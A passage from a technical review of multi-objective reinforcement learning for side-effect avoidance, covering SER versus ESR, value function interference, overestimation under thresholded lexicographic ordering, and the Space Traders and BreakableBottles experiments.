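### Average damage or damage in each episode

When outcomes depend on chance, a threshold can have two meanings. If G is the vector of returns for an episode and U is the utility function, the designer can ask the agent to maximise either of these:

$$U(\mathbb{E}[G]) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}[U(G)]$$

The scalarised expected return (SER) is the utility of the average outcome, while the expected scalarised return (ESR) is the average utility of the individual outcomes. In their work on value-based methods, Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a logistics company, which would use SER because it cares about average time and fuel over many deliveries. ESR is appropriate for a patient choosing a treatment, who cares about their own result.

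The choice between SER and ESR matters in BreakableBottles. The alignment total for an episode is either 0 or −1, so a designer who wants no breakages might set the threshold at −0.5. Under SER, carrying two bottles is acceptable because the average total is −0.271, which is above the threshold, even though 27% of episodes end with a broken bottle. Under ESR, the agent caps each episode's total at −0.5 before averaging. Carrying one bottle at a time then gives −0.5 in every episode, while carrying two gives an average of 0.729 × (−0.5) + 0.271 × (−1) = −0.636, so the agent rejects carrying two.

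ESR is also stricter than most designers would want. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a breakage slightly lowers the average capped value, and because alignment comes first in the ordering, the agent would accept any delay to avoid that chance. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a tolerated probability of failure.

Ordinary Q-values can't support ESR in general because they store only averages. A Q_A of −1 could mean that the robot is certain to wrinkle a rug, or that it has a 20% chance of breaking a vase, with a penalty of 5. With a threshold of −2, the average capped value is −2 for the rug and −2.6 for the vase, but Q_A is −1 for both. Remembering past rewards doesn't help, because the missing information is about the spread of future rewards.

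BreakableBottles is an exception. Its final potential is either 0 or −1, so a total of −0.271 means a 27.1% chance of a breakage. A designer who would accept breakages in 1% of episodes could set the threshold at −0.01 and use ordinary Q-values, if the agent could estimate them that precisely.

### Averages that describe no real outcome

Vamplew and colleagues use the term value function interference for cases where averaged returns lead the agent to the wrong action. This is unrelated to an agent interfering in other people's changes. Their example is a single choice between two actions, each rewarded on three objectives. The utility is twice the first reward minus the product of the other two.

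The first action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability. Either outcome has a utility of 14 − 5 = 9. The second action always gives (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. An agent maximising ESR should therefore prefer the first action. But the first action's average reward is (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5, so an agent with accurate Q-values chooses the second.

Vamplew and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with many combinations of learning rate and exploration, running 100 trials of 500 episodes for each. With learning rates up to 0.7, all but one trial ended with the wrong action. Only very high rates worked. At 0.9, for example, the estimate stays so close to the latest reward that its utility remains above 7. Such an agent barely averages its rewards, and the researchers doubt that these rates would work in more complex problems.

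Interference can occur without any chance in the environment. In their second example, the agent starts in state A, moves to B or C, and then chooses a final action:

| Path | Return | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| B, action 1 | (7, −1, −5) | 9 |
| B, action 2 | (7, −5, −1) | 9 |
| C, action 1 | (8, −3, −3) | 7 |
| C, action 2 | (0, −5, −5) | −25 |

The agent should go to B, where both actions are equally good. If it chooses between them at random, the value it learns for going to B approaches (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5. It therefore goes to C instead, for a utility of 7.

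Breaking ties in a fixed way reduces this error. When agents always chose the lower-numbered action in a tie, 1,493 fewer trials ended with the path through C than with random tie-breaking, a difference equal to almost 30% of all trials. Because this rule also favours going to B, the researchers tested the opposite rule, which favours C. The opposite rule still prevented 1,385 of these errors, so most of the improvement came from removing the randomness.

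Some settings still failed in every trial, probably because the action an agent rates as best changes during learning, which mixes different returns in the same way as random choices. A further test supports this explanation. When the first reward for action 2 at B was lowered by 0.0001, agents found the best path in almost all trials, even with random tie-breaking. The change favours action 1 over action 2 at B, but it doesn't affect how action 1 compares with going to C.

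Ties are less dangerous for TLO with a single alignment threshold. If two actions tie, their task values are equal, and their alignment totals are either equal or both reach the threshold. If both totals reach the threshold, so does their average. Averaging therefore doesn't change how the agent ranks the earlier action that leads to them.

An agent can still misjudge an action if its later behaviour varies. Suppose an agent in Doors sometimes closes the door behind it and sometimes leaves it open. The final potential is 0 in the first case and −1 in the second, so the estimate for opening the door might be −0.5. Neither policy gives −0.5, but the agent relies on this estimate, so it rejects the door and takes the corridor. This also happens with a potential-based reward, because the potential reflects only what the agent has lost so far, not what it will do next.

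Vamplew and colleagues expect more trouble with neural networks. They cite a 2022 study by Schaul and colleagues, which found that deep Q-learning agents change their preferred actions extremely often.

### Values that are too high

Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which is likely to contain a positive error. If every action's value is too high by the same amount, an agent using a weighted sum still makes the same choices, but an agent using a threshold can accept an action it should reject.

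Vamplew and colleagues tested this on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten possible policies, each with a known treasure and travel time. They added positive errors directly to the true values, without any learning, and recorded which policy the agent would choose. They compared a weighted sum, TLO with a threshold on time, and Chebyshev distance, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. For each rule and size of error, they drew 1,000 random sets of weights or thresholds.

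Adding the same error to every value had no effect on the weighted sum. With TLO, even the smallest errors caused a substantial number of wrong choices, and larger errors made almost every choice wrong. Chebyshev distance fell between the two. TLO's mistakes were also worse, measured against the worst possible choice. In one case with a threshold of −13, a policy with a time value of −14 missed the threshold by 1, and an error of 2.5 moved it from eighth place to first.

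When the errors differed between policies, all three rules did worse, but the weighted sum remained much more reliable than TLO. The test isolates the effect of the errors, but it doesn't show how large they would be in a trained agent.

The way an agent updates its tables can also cause overestimation. *gTLO* (2022) describes a version of TLO that updates each objective's Q-values as if the agent will later choose the best action for that objective alone. In Doors, the alignment table would then hold values for going back to close the door, while the task table would hold values for going straight to the goal, although no policy does both.

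Suppose the goal is several cells beyond the open door. At each cell, going forward looks acceptable because the agent could still return, and it looks quicker than returning now. When the agent is next to the goal, the last step would make the open door permanent, so it steps back. From there, going forward looks acceptable again, so the agent can move back and forth indefinitely. Updating both tables with the action the agent actually prefers avoids this contradiction.

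The agent can catch some overestimates because the final potential can't be above 0. If Φ(s) + Q_A is positive, the agent can replace it with 0. This doesn't correct an estimate of −0.19 when the true value is −0.271, because the estimate is already below 0.

### Chance on the way to a threshold

Ding and colleagues examined SER in Space Traders, a small problem in which a ship flies from planet A to planet B and back. On each leg, the ship can take a safe indirect route, take a faster direct route with a 90% chance of success, or teleport instantly with an 85% chance. The designer wants the shortest average time that keeps the average success rate at 88% or higher. Any policy that includes teleporting falls below 88%.

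| Outward leg | Return leg | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 1.00 | 22.0 |
| Indirect | Direct | 0.90 | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 0.90 | 14.5 |
| Direct | Direct | 0.81 | 12.6 |

The best policy is to go out directly and return indirectly. Ordinary multi-objective Q-learning found this policy in one of 20 runs, each lasting 20,000 episodes. Two runs ended with a policy that included teleporting and so did not meet the threshold.

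The agent chooses its return route based only on the success rate from planet B, which leaves out the ships that never reached B. The direct route from B succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the threshold, so the agent takes it. Going out directly as well would lower the success rate for the whole trip to 81%, which is below the threshold, so the agent has to go out indirectly. Gradually lowering the learning rate to zero removed the noise but not this error in how the agent chooses its return route, and all 20 runs settled on this slower policy.

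They then tried three changes. The first penalised failure with −1 and adjusted the threshold to match. The second, MOSS, kept statistics on how often the agent reached each state and on the returns of episodes that did not reach it. The third made the agent choose one of the nine complete policies before taking any action. The table gives the number of runs out of 20 that ended with the best policy.

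| Method | Decaying learning rate | Constant learning rate | Modified problem, decaying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0 | 1 | – |
| Penalty for failure | 20 | 10 | 0 (with an extra state before failure) |
| MOSS | 20 | 15 | 0 (with the travel times of the legs swapped) |
| Choosing a complete policy | 20 | 14 | 20 and 19 |

The first two methods worked on the original problem but failed completely after small changes to it. MOSS failed because its statistics included exploratory episodes, which made the best policy look less successful than it was. Choosing a complete policy is reliable but impractical, because even BreakableBottles, with 240 states, would have 3²⁴⁰ policies.

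The third method also isolates the effect of noise, because the agent makes only one choice per episode. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the estimated success rate of a policy that succeeds 90% of the time has a standard deviation of about 0.02. The policy's actual success rate exceeds the threshold by about the same amount, so it is not surprising that six of the 20 runs ended with another policy. In one run, a series of lucky flights temporarily made the policy with two direct legs look acceptable.

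These results also show a limit on what a potential can do. The success reward in Space Traders is already a change in a potential, which is 1 after a successful return and 0 everywhere else. The reward with a penalty is also a change in a potential, which is −1 after a failure. But the agent succeeded with the penalty because its algorithm added up expected past rewards instead of actual ones. After a direct outward flight, the expected past reward is −0.1. The direct return is worth 0.8, so its total is 0.7, below the adjusted threshold of 0.76. The indirect return is worth 1, so its total is 0.9, above the threshold.

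If the agent calculated its past reward from the potential at planet B, it would get 0. The direct return would then total 0.8, and the agent would choose it and revert to the slower policy. So a table based only on the environment state doesn't guarantee the best policy when chance matters and the threshold applies to the average over all episodes.

### Other remedies

Ding and colleagues recommend further work on policy-gradient methods, which adjust the whole policy at once instead of choosing an action separately in each state. These methods often produce policies that choose actions at random, which is unacceptable in some applications. However, Ding and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which policies trained this way usually became deterministic.

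Both papers also suggest learning the distribution of returns instead of their average. In the two-action example, an agent that knew the two possible outcomes of the first action could calculate the utility of each, average the utilities to get 9, and choose correctly. For the alignment objective with γ = 1, the agent would only need the probability of each possible final potential, which is manageable if there are few possible values.

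Vamplew and colleagues describe another solution, from Cai and colleagues (2023), that uses potential-based shaping differently. After each step, the agent calculates the utility of its accumulated rewards and receives the change in that utility as a single reward. These changes add up to the utility of the whole episode, so an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise ESR without interference. However, the agent no longer has the separate values that make its choices easier to explain.

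The alignment potential allows a simpler version of this, because the state already determines the accumulated loss. The designer can cap the potential itself instead of capping the Q-values:

$$\Phi_\tau(s) = \min(\Phi(s),\tau)$$

With a threshold of −2, wrinkling a rug then gives a reward of 0 and breaking a vase worth 5 gives −3. The Q-values average the capped damage of individual episodes, as ESR requires, and the table still needs only the environment state. Neither paper tests this combination.

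If the agent put this objective strictly first, it could still refuse every risk, and small errors in the learned values would determine its choices when the risks were nearly equal. Adding the capped reward to the task reward with a weight would avoid both problems, but the designer would again have to decide how heavily to penalise damage relative to task reward. In BreakableBottles, carrying two bottles has an average task return of 41.6, compared with 36 for carrying one at a time, so the penalty for a breakage would have to exceed about 20.5 units of task reward to make the agent carry one at a time.
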